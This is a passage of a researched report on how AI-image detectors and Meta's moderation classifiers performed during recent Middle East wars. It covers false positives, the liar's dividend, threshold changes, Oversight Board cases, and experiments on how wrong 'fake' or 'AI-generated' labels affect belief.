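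The café video is probably a different kind of case, in which a tool detects a real alteration and people conclude that the whole scene is invented. If software blurred the background, Hive may have correctly detected that change. But Hive's result was a single percentage, which could not show that the alteration might be limited to the background and did not justify the claim that Netanyahu was dead.

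People can also create this confusion deliberately. In April 2024, someone used AI to give an injured man a third leg in a photograph of him at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Others then circulated the altered copy as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. A detector would have been right to flag that copy, but the conclusion people drew from it would still have been false. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept circulating, according to Alimardani and Rigot.

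Marking the part of an image that seems altered would reduce such misunderstandings, and AI or Not said in 2023 that it was working on this. The feature would help someone who wants to know what happened, but it would not stop a partisan from posting only the headline figure.

A percentage alone cannot show whether an image or video is fake. The tool that examined the fake funeral picture gave it 97%, and Hive gave the authentic café video 96.9%. The scores came from different products and may not mean the same thing, but a reader who saw both screenshots would reasonably give them equal weight.

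### How a wrong flag helps people deny evidence

People dismissed inconvenient pictures long before detectors existed. When a detector wrongly flags a real picture as fake, the dismissal becomes more persuasive because the detector seems neutral. Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, told Chowdhury that machine verification "feels more objective than human judgment".

The flag also leaves the work of proof to those who say the image is real. Posting a detector's result takes a minute, but refuting it may take several forensic teams, a map and a visit to a coroner, and most people who saw the screenshot will never see the reply. As Alimardani and Rigot point out, someone who wants to hide an atrocity can do so without winning the argument, by keeping people unsure while the event is still in the news.

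Correctly exposing a fake can also help discredit authentic images. In April 2026 the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and claimed that it showed the Iranian government's massacre of protesters that January. The killings were real, but few authentic pictures got out because guards at checkpoints had searched phones and detained people who carried protest footage. When fact-checkers correctly exposed Yakoby's picture, they also gave the government an example to cite when it called the remaining evidence foreign propaganda. A detector that correctly flagged the picture would have had the same effect.

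The liar's dividend does not always favor the same side. The false verdicts on the burned child and the café video hurt Israel's government, and the doubts about the graves hurt Iranians. 404 Media also used another public detector to test a news photograph of a Palestinian journalist killed by Israeli bombing, and it put the likelihood that the image was artificial at 52%. That is barely above even odds, but anyone who wanted to deny the death could have quoted it as a finding that the photograph was probably fake. Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* (2026), an AFP report, adds that social media users falsely accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-made picture of a crowd in Tehran celebrating Iran's new supreme leader.

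People who wrongly call footage fake may still be right to distrust whoever released it. In May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid organisation with American and Israeli backing, released a video of Palestinians cheering as they waited for food. Many viewers called it AI-generated. Farid found no sign that it was, but Alimardani and Rigot regard the video as propaganda because the cheering concealed hunger and killings around the organisation's sites. A detector could correctly classify the video as authentic without showing whether its message was honest, and supporters might present that result as an endorsement.

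View counts do not show how many people these false verdicts persuaded. A post with 21 million views may have convinced a large audience, or it may have mostly reached people who already believed the claim or were angry at it. Measuring the effect would require experiments that compare people who saw such a claim with similar people who did not.

### Saeed Ismail and suspicion without a detector

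People also made false accusations without using detectors, as they did against Saeed Ismail, the displaced young man in Gaza. In May 2025 a pseudonymous Bluesky account with more than 20,000 followers, Rev. Howard Arson, pointed to the garbled words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on Ismail's blanket. Arson guessed that someone had asked an AI tool for a realistic blanket and that parts of the request had ended up in the picture.

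Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, which his mother had bought at a market before the war, but the accusations continued. For *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*, Gizmodo confirmed his identity by checking his Palestinian ID and making a video call in which he walked around the room and showed the view from his window. The fundraising site GoFundMe had also verified his campaign. Arson removed the accusation but remained sceptical, and would not give Gizmodo a real name.

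Arson told Gizmodo that people get this wrong because seeing a lot of AI images leads them to assume that half of everything they look at is synthetic. This is a base-rate error. Someone who assumes this will treat garbled text as near-proof that an image is AI-made, but where few images are AI-made, most of those with garbled text could still be real.

The same thing happened to Sahar AlAjrami, who was photographed among rubble in Gaza with two of her children. Her sandals had a panda's head and a string of nonsense words on them, which people took as signs of AI. Arson, who had also believed the picture was fake, later found the same sandals in a Libyan shop's listing from June 2022, before AI image generators were widely available. While people online were examining the photograph, AlAjrami was trying to get treatment for her ten-year-old son, who she said had been shot in the foot by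 an Israeli drone.

A good detector might have helped Ismail by giving his supporters a result to cite against Arson's guess. It might also have wrongly flagged a compressed phone picture as fake and made things worse. The larger difference between him and Netanyahu was their ability to answer an accusation. Netanyahu could call on an ambassador, and fact-checkers in several countries examined his video within days. Ismail spent hours telling strangers that he was real, from an account with far less influence than his accuser's, while trying to raise money for food.

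### Why famous cases cannot give an error rate

Calculating a detector's false positive rate requires a count of all the authentic images it examined, including those it passed. Nobody outside the companies has that count. If people ran a million authentic pictures through a detector, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 wrong flags and a rate of 5% would produce 50,000. Journalists could find two spectacular examples in either case, so such examples can't establish the rate. NewsGuard's audit was small, but its staff could estimate a rate because they started with pictures they knew to be authentic.

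The way these cases became known also favours dramatic errors. People have no reason to post a correct result on an ordinary picture, while a wrong result about a dead child or a prime minister can reach millions and then attract investigators. Fact-checkers do report correct flags, as Dawn did with the fake funeral picture, but those stories usually become known as debunked fakes rather than as detector successes.

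The known cases include only errors that someone could prove. Netanyahu could be filmed again, and the cemetery in Minab could be checked against satellite maps. But a witness who keeps the phone pointed at the ground for fear of being seen may photograph only blood on a pavement, with nothing to match to a map. Contacts in Shiraz, Iran, sent WITNESS pictures of this kind in January 2026. If a detector wrongly flagged one, the error might never be proved, so the known cases probably under-represent the people least able to show that their images are real.

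Counting accusations does not solve the problem either. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, assessed 1,200 posts about the Gaza conflict that mentioned AI. About a quarter of them made what ISD's *How the specter of AI has distracted from the reality* calls a "broad accusation" of AI generation. Because the sample included only posts that mentioned AI, this share cannot be generalised to all posts about the war. An accusation also need not involve a detector.

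Fact-checkers' findings suggest that the risk of a wrong accusation has changed over time. Poynter (2023) reported that most of the false war footage fact-checkers examined in October 2023 was real material from another place or year, and that AI fakes were few. A stranger who called a graphic picture AI-made was then likely to be wrong, and one of X's Community Notes contained that mistake before it disappeared. By April 2026 AFP had published more than 500 debunks about the war with Iran, and between a fifth and a quarter involved AI. Suspicion had become more reasonable, but these figures cover only items that fact-checkers had already found false or misleading. The share made by AI could be far smaller among all the pictures from a war, including the authentic ones that nobody questioned.

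## What audits and internal records show about platform classifiers in wartime

Outsiders have seen parts of Meta's records through a review the company commissioned, its answers to questions from the Oversight Board, and leaked documents. Most of this material concerns classifiers for hate speech, incitement, graphic violence or support for terrorism, not misinformation.

### BSR's review of May 2021

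In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to eleven days of war between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board asked Meta to commission an independent review of whether it moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and Meta hired the consultancy BSR. BSR interviewed Meta employees and people affected by the company's decisions, studied individual removals and account restrictions, and saw internal data on decisions made by reviewers and software.

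Meta's software found possible violations before any user reported them, which the company calls proactive detection, at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed much of the gap to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations and to the company having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

BSR also found more wrongful removals in Arabic than in Hebrew, even after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language in Israel and the Palestinian territories. More detection alone could reflect more forbidden posts in Arabic. Some of the difference in wrongful removals would come from the lack of a hostile-speech classifier for Hebrew, since no such tool could wrongly flag Hebrew posts.

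Meta's moderation errors had mixed effects on Hebrew speakers. Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting, and because it had no Hebrew classifier, it left up more Hebrew posts that broke its rules. It also removed some Israelis' posts and account features by mistake.

BSR thought that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the classifiers learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom may not have understood it. If so, Meta could easily have missed the problem, because a classifier that had learned its reviewers' mistakes would match their decisions when they checked its work, and so appear accurate. The Intercept reported in *Facebook Report Concludes Company Censorship Violated Palestinian Human Rights* (2022) that the Arabic system "doesn't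 work well", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. BSR inferred the weakness from how Meta had trained the classifiers and recommended that Meta investigate it.

A wrongful removal could also add a strike to the user's account, and enough strikes made the user's other posts less visible. Strikes for supporting a designated terrorist group carried heavier penalties than strikes for inciting violence. Meta cancelled a strike if the user won an appeal, but BSR found that wrong strikes stayed in place for people who had not appealed. Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find in searches, but not when it moved their posts down other people's feeds. A Palestinian journalist could therefore lose much of her audience because of a mistake she had not appealed, without knowing that Meta had demoted her posts.

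Some content lost audience for reasons other than a penalty. During the fighting, Meta deliberately reduced the visibility of all posts that had been reshared repeatedly, regardless of their content, and two Instagram faults affected the reach of stories worldwide on 5 and 6 May. Users could not tell these causes apart, so many reasonably suspected censorship.

Cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta did not have enough Arabic and Hebrew speakers to review them. BSR could not calculate how much worse the system performed in one language than the other, because nobody had measured how common forbidden posts were in Israel or the Palestinian territories. The earlier equation for false positive rates implies that a language with more forbidden posts can have more wrongful removals even if its flags are equally reliable. BSR found that Meta made mistakes affecting Arabic speakers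 in particular and identified several likely causes, but it gave no error rate.

### Lower thresholds in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta changed several automated systems at about the same time. The changes affected different content, but accounts often treat them as a single change.

The best-known change was to Instagram's filters for hostile comments. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that Meta strengthened the filters for the region, then strengthened them again only for the Palestinian territories after hateful comments kept appearing, especially from there. According to Ynetnews's summary of the story, Meta first lowered the score at which the filter acts from 80% to 40%, which had the effect it wanted in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, and then lowered it to 25% for Palestinians.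 The filter would then act on a comment scoring 30% if it came from the Palestinian territories but not if it came from Israel.

Meta said it was trying to match the results in other regions. It may have succeeded, but that does not show that the lower threshold was fair. More hostile comments can get through because people write more of them or because the classifier scores hostile comments in the local dialect too low. In the second case, Palestinians are harmed by the model's weakness, because a lower threshold also catches more of their harmless comments. BSR had warned Meta about that possible weakness a year earlier.

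Harmless comments may also have received high scores. A letter from Senator Warren's office cites reports that Instagram labelled the Palestinian flag emoji "potentially offensive". If a filter scores a national flag as hostile, lowering its threshold will catch many ordinary expressions of support.

Meta separately lowered the thresholds at which its software removed posts. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) confirms this for the classifier that detects graphic violence, and its *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023) confirms it for hate speech, incitement and bullying. Meta told the Board that the changes covered content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The hostage decision supports the newspaper's report that Meta became stricter about hostile speech, but it does not confirm the percentages or the special setting for Palestinians. Meta had called the measures temporary,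 but by 11 December, two months after the attack, it had not restored the old thresholds.

On 13 October Meta also announced that it would lower the threshold at which it stopped recommending posts that might break its rules or came close to doing so. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) includes the company's admission that such steps could risk "inadvertently limiting harmless or even helpful content". Meta acknowledged that users outside the European Union could not appeal when it showed their posts to fewer people.

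These cases show that a company can make its software much stricter during a war without publishing the new thresholds or, apparently, setting a date to restore the old ones. However, none of the systems checked whether a post was true.

### The hospital and the hostage

The Al-Shifa video showed injured and lifeless people, including children, on the ground near the hospital. Meta's software removed it from Instagram under a rule against showing internal organs. The user who posted it appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal automatically because its classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule. After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta could not determine whether the video showed internal organs. Meta said that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness of the attack.

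The high confidence suggests that the software might have removed the video under the old threshold too, although people often cite this case as an example of what a lower threshold does. The clearer failures were that the software gave a confident score on a question people could not settle, and that the appeal relied on the classifiers again. A classifier that misclassifies a video once will usually make the same mistake the second time. The Oversight Board found a similar practice in a later decision on three Facebook posts from the war. Users had asked Meta to take the posts down, and an automated tool closed their appeals without human review.

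The other decision concerned a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they took her away on a motorbike. About a week after the attack, a user posted it on Facebook and urged people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta prohibited footage showing the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, even if the user condemned the attack. It had added this video to a bank of prohibited material so that its software could remove every copy.

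The software enforced Meta's rule as intended, and the Oversight Board accepted that the rule was reasonable at first. The rule protected the hostages' dignity and made it harder for Hamas's supporters to celebrate the kidnappings. But families soon began sharing videos of the hostages to plead for their release, and the Israeli government used them to answer people who denied the attack. Around 20 October, Meta began allowing the footage from selected accounts that receive extra review. On 16 November it extended the exception to all accounts, but only for new posts, and it did not announce the change until 5 December. The Board concluded that Meta should have acted sooner.

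A better classifier would not have saved that post, because the rule made no exception for why someone shared the video. A matching system can also keep enforcing a rule after the company has changed it. The New Arab's *Documents reveal Meta's bias in moderating Arabic content over Hebrew* (2024) reports that a former employee told The Guardian that staff had mistakenly added images to a bank after 7 October and had no process for removing them. Meta replied that removing an item added by mistake was "relatively easy". The leaked documents describe the slightly different problem of clearing whole groups of matched images after a policy decision makes them acceptable. Both statements could be true, since deleting one known image is much easier than finding every image a new decision affects.

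### Human Rights Watch's cases

In October 2023 Human Rights Watch asked people to send evidence that social media companies had censored posts about Israel and Palestine, whatever view the posts expressed. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports by email. Its researchers examined the screenshots, platform notices and context, and left out cases that had too little evidence or involved speech that could incite violence. They kept 1,050 cases from Facebook and Instagram, of which 1,049 involved support for Palestinians and one involved support for Israel.

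Human Rights Watch warns that its cases may not reflect the overall pattern, so this split does not show that Meta was a thousand times as likely to censor one side. People who already believed that Meta was censoring them had more reason to answer the organisation's appeal for reports. The appeal appeared in English and Arabic on Instagram, X and TikTok, but in Hebrew only on X, so people who used Instagram in Hebrew were less likely to see it. Most of the reported posts were in English, so they also provide little evidence about Arabic classifiers.

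The cases show that the problem took several forms and was widespread, with posts from more than 60 countries. In over 300 of them, users provided evidence that they had been unable to appeal. Some users had trouble responding to the request for evidence because Instagram flagged it as spam when they tried to repost or comment on it.

Software was only one possible cause of the removals. Human Rights Watch also blamed Meta's rules on praising designated groups and its apparent deference to governments. Israel's state attorney reportedly sent platforms 9,500 removal requests in the first weeks of the war, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and the platforms complied with 94%. The researchers assessed whether human-rights law protected the speech, not whether a classifier had applied Meta's policy accurately, so some removals may have been correct under Meta's rules. Only Meta could separate these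 causes, and Human Rights Watch complained that the company published no data on how often its automated systems were wrong.

### Where the 77% figure comes from

Critics of Meta often repeat that 77% of its terrorism flags in Arabic were wrong. The number comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. ISD's *The Facebook Papers* dates them to late 2020, so the figure predates both the 2021 war and the one that began in 2023.

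Later accounts disagree about whether it measured errors by human moderators or by algorithms. The Associated Press story *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021) reports that human moderators "flag inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 percent of the time". The digital-rights group EFF, citing a 2020 document in January 2025, attributed the errors to algorithms, as does Lien and Vishwanath's *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*. None of these accounts gives the number of posts Facebook checked or explains how it chose them.

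The denominator of the 77% figure matters even more than who made the mistakes. If 77% of flagged posts were harmless, precision was 23%. At that precision, if 1% of posts supported terrorism and the system caught 90% of them, it would have wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless posts. If the system instead flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, Facebook would have been almost unusable in Arabic. The first reading is far more plausible, but the published descriptions do not confirm it.

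According to MPR News, Facebook admitted in the same documents that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. This figure is easier to interpret than the 77%, though it is probably higher than the error rate for all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have done nothing wrong. Another internal document describes the company as "incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic". Together these records are good evidence that Facebook had a serious problem enforcing its terrorism rules in Arabic in 2020. The 77% figure should not be used as an error rate for Meta's current systems, and it did not measure errors in detecting misinformation.

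Facebook's system could be too strict and too lax at the same time. ISD, which helped Politico review some of the documents, found that the system also failed to detect violent hate speech and terrorist content in Arabic.

### A correct flag on the Haifa video

A fabricated video of Haifa provides rare evidence about a misinformation classifier in wartime. On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel began bombing Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-generated video of a city in smoking ruins, with the text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down" across the picture. Iranian missiles were falling on Haifa at around that time. The page presented itself as a news source, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The video received more than 700,000 views.

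Meta had several chances to act. Its misinformation classifier flagged the post on the day it appeared and sent it to the fact-checkers' queue, where nobody reviewed it. Six users filed nine reports, but an automated system ranked them too low for human review. Several commenters said the video was AI-generated. The news agency AFP had debunked a nearly identical TikTok video, but the Oversight Board thinks the added text may have kept Meta's software from applying AFP's rating to the Facebook copy.

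When the Board took up the case, Meta defended its decision to leave the post alone, partly because none of its outside partners had warned about it. The Board found it unacceptable to wait for partners, many of whom had complained that Meta had become less responsive. Meta's own delay was another reason it did nothing, since its policy staff decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. Weeks later, the Board found several unlabeled copies and screenshots of the post on Meta's platforms.

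Meta left its thresholds unchanged during this crisis. Lower thresholds would not have helped with the video, because the classifier had already flagged it, and they would have sent more posts to fact-checkers who could not keep up. Ranking the queue by views might have helped, as might having Meta's own staff look at viral posts that both users and the classifier had flagged.

One case cannot show how often Meta's classifier misses fabricated war footage, but the missing label in this case did not mean the detector had failed.

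### Why Meta could not label the video automatically

Meta had three labels for manipulated media. "AI Info" told users that AI was involved in making the content. "High Risk" was for digitally created or altered media that could seriously deceive the public about an important matter, and "High Risk AI" was for such media when there was also reliable evidence that AI was used.

Meta's software could add only the AI Info label, and only to still images, by reading metadata that many image generators write into their files. Unlike Hive's detector, it did not examine the picture itself for traces of AI, so it would not label an image without that metadata. For video and audio, Meta depended on users to disclose that they had used AI, which someone running a fake news page has good reason not to do. Meta could penalise people who failed to disclose, but told the Board that it did so only after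 repeated failures and when a case reached its specialist staff.

Only Meta's own policy team could decide to apply the two High Risk labels, and nobody had sent the Haifa video to that team before the Board asked about it. This restriction makes sense for a label that publicly accuses someone of deception, but it means Meta can label very few posts during a war.

The Board cites a study in which only some of the images and videos made with Meta's own AI tools, where metadata should be available, carried Content Credentials and received the right label. Detecting more video would require either much wider use of these credentials or a classifier that examines the footage, which would bring back the risk of false positives.

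### Lost evidence of war crimes

Classifiers for graphic or terrorist content can remove evidence of atrocities because the evidence resembles the content they are built to detect. A video of dead civilians contains gore, and an armed group's own recording of an execution is both propaganda and possible trial evidence. The software receives much the same images whether a killer, a survivor or a human-rights group uploads them.

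MPR News reports that archives of the Syrian civil war disappeared from Facebook, but it does not establish how many of the removals were automatic. Syrian journalists and activists also complained that online supporters of President Bashar al-Assad were mass-reporting dissidents' posts to get them taken down. People incriminated by the footage could therefore use the reporting system to try to get it removed.

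Meta's rules let people share some graphic footage to condemn abuses, normally behind a warning screen. In the Al-Shifa case, the Oversight Board found that the automated systems did not seem to be set up to apply a warning screen when a caption showed that footage was shared for this purpose. It was also unclear whether they could send such videos to a human reviewer. A classifier that can do neither can only delete the footage or leave it fully visible.

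Appeals restore little of this material, because the person who posted it may have no internet connection or may be dead. By 17 December 2023, the Committee to Protect Journalists had confirmed the deaths of at least 64 journalists and media workers in the war, 57 of them Palestinian. Instead of deleting a video, a platform could hide it from the public and keep a copy for investigators, with its upload time and account details. BSR recommended in 2022 that Meta find a way to store content that victims might later need, even where no law required it. In December 2023, Human Rights Watch was still asking for such an archive, along with access for independent investigators.

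An archive could expose witnesses if a government or a hacker obtained their account details, so it would need limits on who may search it as much as on what it keeps. A platform also has to decide what to save before anyone knows which videos a court will want. Investigators may ignore a video that is still online because a misinformation system wrongly labeled it "fake".

### Missing languages and other platforms

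The Haugen documents describe much weaker systems in some other countries. According to MPR News, Facebook had no list of local slurs and hateful terms for Afghanistan, so it could not build filters to catch the worst posts. MPR News also reports that the company had not translated its pages on hate speech and misinformation into Dari and Pashto. In internal reports, Facebook acknowledged that it had failed to stop hate speech against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. EFF notes that the company had only two Burmese-speaking moderators in 2015, when hostility to the Rohingya was already extreme.

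A platform with no classifier for a language will produce no automated false positives in that language, which can look like accuracy in a table of errors. In Myanmar, the harm came from content that Facebook left up, so a report that counted only wrongful removals would have made its moderation there look excellent.

Company statistics can hide missed posts in a similar way. Facebook boasted that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found more than 90% before anyone reported it. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane compares this with a disclosure by Haugen indicating that Facebook removed as little as 3–5% of all hate speech. Both figures can be true. If users post 100,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 4,000, of which its software found 3,700 first, the software found over 92% of the removed messages, but 96% of all the hateful messages stayed up.

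Human review does not always correct these weaknesses, because the reviewer may not understand the language either. A leaked document that Lien and Vishwanath examined describes moderators judging Mandarin posts from English machine translations. In one example, a phrase that means "You go die" was translated as "Monkey", so a reviewer who saw only the translation could not recognise the death wish. Lien and Vishwanath showed four such phrases to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and the translations to English speakers in the United States, and the two groups differed significantly over whether the phrases broke the rules. The test was small, with only four short insults, and they discarded the answers of 99 of the 274 English speakers for failing attention checks.

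Leaked documents also vary in quality. New America's *Meta's Missteps* explains that many of Haugen's documents are conversations among employees on an internal discussion board. These can reveal problems the company had not admitted in public, but an employee's estimate may rest on a small sample or a guess.

All of this evidence comes from one company, Meta. Human Rights Watch received fewer complaints about TikTok and X than about Facebook and Instagram, but it notes that Meta's platforms have many more users. The smaller number of complaints is not evidence that TikTok's or X's classifiers make fewer mistakes.

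### What an invited review can establish

BSR's consultants could ask employees what had gone wrong and compare their explanations with case files, which is a particularly good way to find causes. For example, they discovered that there was no Hebrew classifier and learned how a contractor's employee had come to block #AlAqsa. No outsider could have found either by posting test images.

BSR's review of Meta is poorly suited to producing figures that the public can check. BSR states that Meta's data was not reliable enough to publish in detail, so it reports that detection rates were "significantly higher" in Arabic without giving the rates. It also relied on Meta to supply accurate and complete information. In a disclaimer, BSR says the findings should not be treated as an audit or certification, but journalists and campaigners have often used them that way.

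The company under review also controls much of the timing. BSR finished its work in April 2022, almost a year after the fighting. Meta had promised to release the report in the first quarter of that year but published it in September, after more than a dozen civil society groups protested the delay. A review this late can improve the response to the next crisis, but it can't help people while their posts are disappearing during the war. In its response to the report, which The Intercept obtained, Meta stated that publishing the response was not an "admission, agreement with, or acceptance of" any of the findings.

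The Oversight Board chooses its own cases and can question Meta about them. In the Haifa case, this revealed that the classifier had worked but the queue had failed. However, the Board reviews only a few posts at a time, mostly appealed ones, so it cannot calculate an error rate from them.

Even full access would not be enough if the company had never collected the necessary data. The New Arab reports that Meta had human experts measure the precision of its moderation in many languages, but according to the leaked documents, scoring some Hebrew decisions was "unfeasible" because there was no translation. The former employee said Meta reviewed Hebrew only on an "ad hoc" basis. BSR had been asked to compare Arabic and Hebrew. Three years after the events BSR examined, Meta was still not measuring the two languages the same way.

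## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to labels

Experiments can measure how many readers believe a wrong label, which a platform cannot learn from its records of wrongly labelled posts. Researchers show the same true story to similar groups of people and give only one group the wrong label. The main experiments used headlines and political news, mostly American, rather than war footage, and none used a verdict from an image detector.

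### Chatbots that call true headlines false

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check under each one, some could click to reveal that fact-check, and some saw fact-checks written by people. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

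ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as unsure. Of the true headlines, it labelled three as true, four as false and 13 as unsure. Belief in the four true headlines labelled false was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks than among people who saw none, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 19 points. Willingness to share those headlines did not differ significantly.

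ChatGPT's uncertain answers about two false headlines also made participants 9 points more likely to believe them. A detector that answers "inconclusive" could therefore make some fakes more believable, although two headlines are weak evidence.

Overall, ChatGPT's answers did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The human fact-checks did, widening the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points. But this comparison favoured the human fact-checks, which gave plain verdicts and commented on the publisher's reputation. So it doesn't show that people would trust a human more than a chatbot that gave the same answer.

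If 1% of headlines were false and the error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of the headlines ChatGPT labeled false would actually be false.

Newer chatbots do better. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied more than 1.5 million requests from X users who asked Grok or Perplexity, another AI service, to check a post. In an experiment, the bots' answers made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. *Fact-check?* (2026), which has the latest accuracy figures from this research, found that on 188 posts Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. An earlier version reported a wider gap, 54.5% against 64.0%.

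The finding that chatbot fact-checks don't help is therefore probably out of date. But the newer bots improve beliefs because people follow their verdicts, so wrong verdicts can presumably still mislead people. Because agreement among fact-checkers is low, people can also reasonably dispute whether the labels on many posts are wrong.

### Misplaced warnings about accurate reports

Psychologists use the term "tainted truth effect" for the damage that a false warning does to accurate information. In an online experiment in April 2017, 434 Americans watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about them. Half then saw a warning that some of the article was inaccurate. The warning was false for some of these people, who had read an entirely accurate article. Everyone then answered 20 questions about what the video had shown.

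On nine of the questions, the wrong warning lowered the share of correct answers by about 8 percentage points. On the other 11, it lowered the share by about 5 points, which could be chance. People who read the accurate article and then saw the warning got 68–70% right, compared with 59% for people who had read only a vague article, so the warning removed only part of the benefit of reading an accurate article. It also made people rate the article as less credible.

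These participants had watched the speeches themselves. A wrong label could similarly make someone who saw the damage from an air strike before reading about it less sure of the details. But the questions covered minor points, such as how many jobs a new subway line had created, so the result does not suggest that people would doubt an explosion they had seen.

### Wrong "AI-generated" labels

Readers may take an "AI-generated" label to mean that a story is false. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this in two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, Americans rated 16 headlines, and one group saw half of the human-written headlines wrongly labelled as AI-generated. The wrong label lowered perceived accuracy by about 2 percentage points and willingness to share by nearly 4 points, compared with unlabelled human-written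 headlines. The effect was similar for true and false headlines.

AI labels lowered ratings by 2.7 points on average, while labels that said "False" lowered them by 9.3. The labels had no measurable effect on trust in news generally or on belief in unlabelled headlines.

The second experiment, which included British participants, examined why the AI label lowered ratings. Some participants learned that "AI-generated" meant only that software had polished a journalist's text, and the label had no measurable effect on their ratings. Others learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and they reacted much like people who had received no explanation. So without an explanation, people assume that AI did everything. The same assumption could explain why some viewers took a flag on the video of Netanyahu in a café as proof that the whole scene was invented.

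The effect could be larger for war photographs than for headlines, because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, while a headline can be true no matter who wrote it. Someone who believes an "AI-generated" label on a picture of a bombed school loses the main reason to accept it as proof.

A more recent experiment found that AI labels did not change how persuasive political messages were. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 Americans read messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. AI had written all the messages, but some participants were told that a human expert had. Most participants believed the label, but the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points regardless of what it said.

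This result conflicts less with Altay and Gilardi's than it seems to, because readers can judge an argument about student athletes on its merits but have to take a news headline largely on trust. The effect on headlines was also only a few points, which an experiment of this size could miss.

People's own predictions can make labels seem more powerful than they are. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, about 60% of participants said that AI labels would make them less willing to share a headline. The measured effect was much weaker than that answer suggests, though the two are compatible if many people changed their ratings slightly.

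### Politicians who call true reports fake

Five experiments with 15,287 Americans, run from February 2021 to November 2022, tested whether politicians gain from the liar's dividend. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive remark. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician dismissed the report as misinformation. One version of the reply stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

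After written reports, both replies raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

Video was harder to dismiss. The researchers tested each reply twice against video, and only one of the four tests showed a gain, for the reply blaming opponents just after the 2022 midterm elections. However, these experiments ended before realistic AI video became common, although the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the fourth. A politician today might have more success dismissing a real video, especially with a detector's result to cite.

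Whether the replies worked by changing what people believed is less clear. Early experiments found no significant change in how many people believed the scandal. The last one used a clearer question, and the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 36%. Some people may support a politician who attacks the media even if they think the report is true.

Part of the gain may also come from denying the story in any form. Politicians who called a report misinformation got more support than those who apologised, but not significantly more than those who simply denied it. Politicians benefited from denials long before deepfakes, so not all of the gain in these experiments is evidence of a new problem.

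### Whether a correction restores belief

The studies by DeVerna and colleagues and by Altay and Gilardi debriefed participants at the end but did not report measuring participants' beliefs again afterward. Their results therefore show the immediate harm of a wrong label, but not how much of that harm a correction would undo.

One of the liar's dividend experiments tested a correction. Some participants saw the politician's false claim of misinformation followed by a fact-check rejecting it, and the politician's gain in support practically disappeared. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 standard deviations in that comparison. The result also concerns support for the politician, not belief in the report.

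The experiment with the congressional speeches offers indirect evidence about the effect of withdrawing a wrong label. Participants who read an article with false details later got 46% of the questions about those details right, compared with 59% for those who read the vague article. A justified warning raised the figure from 46% to 52%, recovering about half of the loss. A review of 25 earlier studies also found that such warnings halved the effect of misinformation on average. If withdrawing a wrong label works similarly, some of the doubt the label caused will remain.

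Corrections may also weaken over time. In another experiment, people learned that certain news stories were false, but two weeks later many believed them again. Doubts caused by a wrong label might fade too, or people might remember that someone called a photograph fake and forget that the accusation was withdrawn.

None of these experiments reproduced the case of the photograph of the burned child, in which a detector classified a real picture as AI-generated and the detector's developer later withdrew the result. In the experiments, the people who needed the correction saw it, which rarely happens on a social network.

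### Agreeing with the decision and accepting the judge

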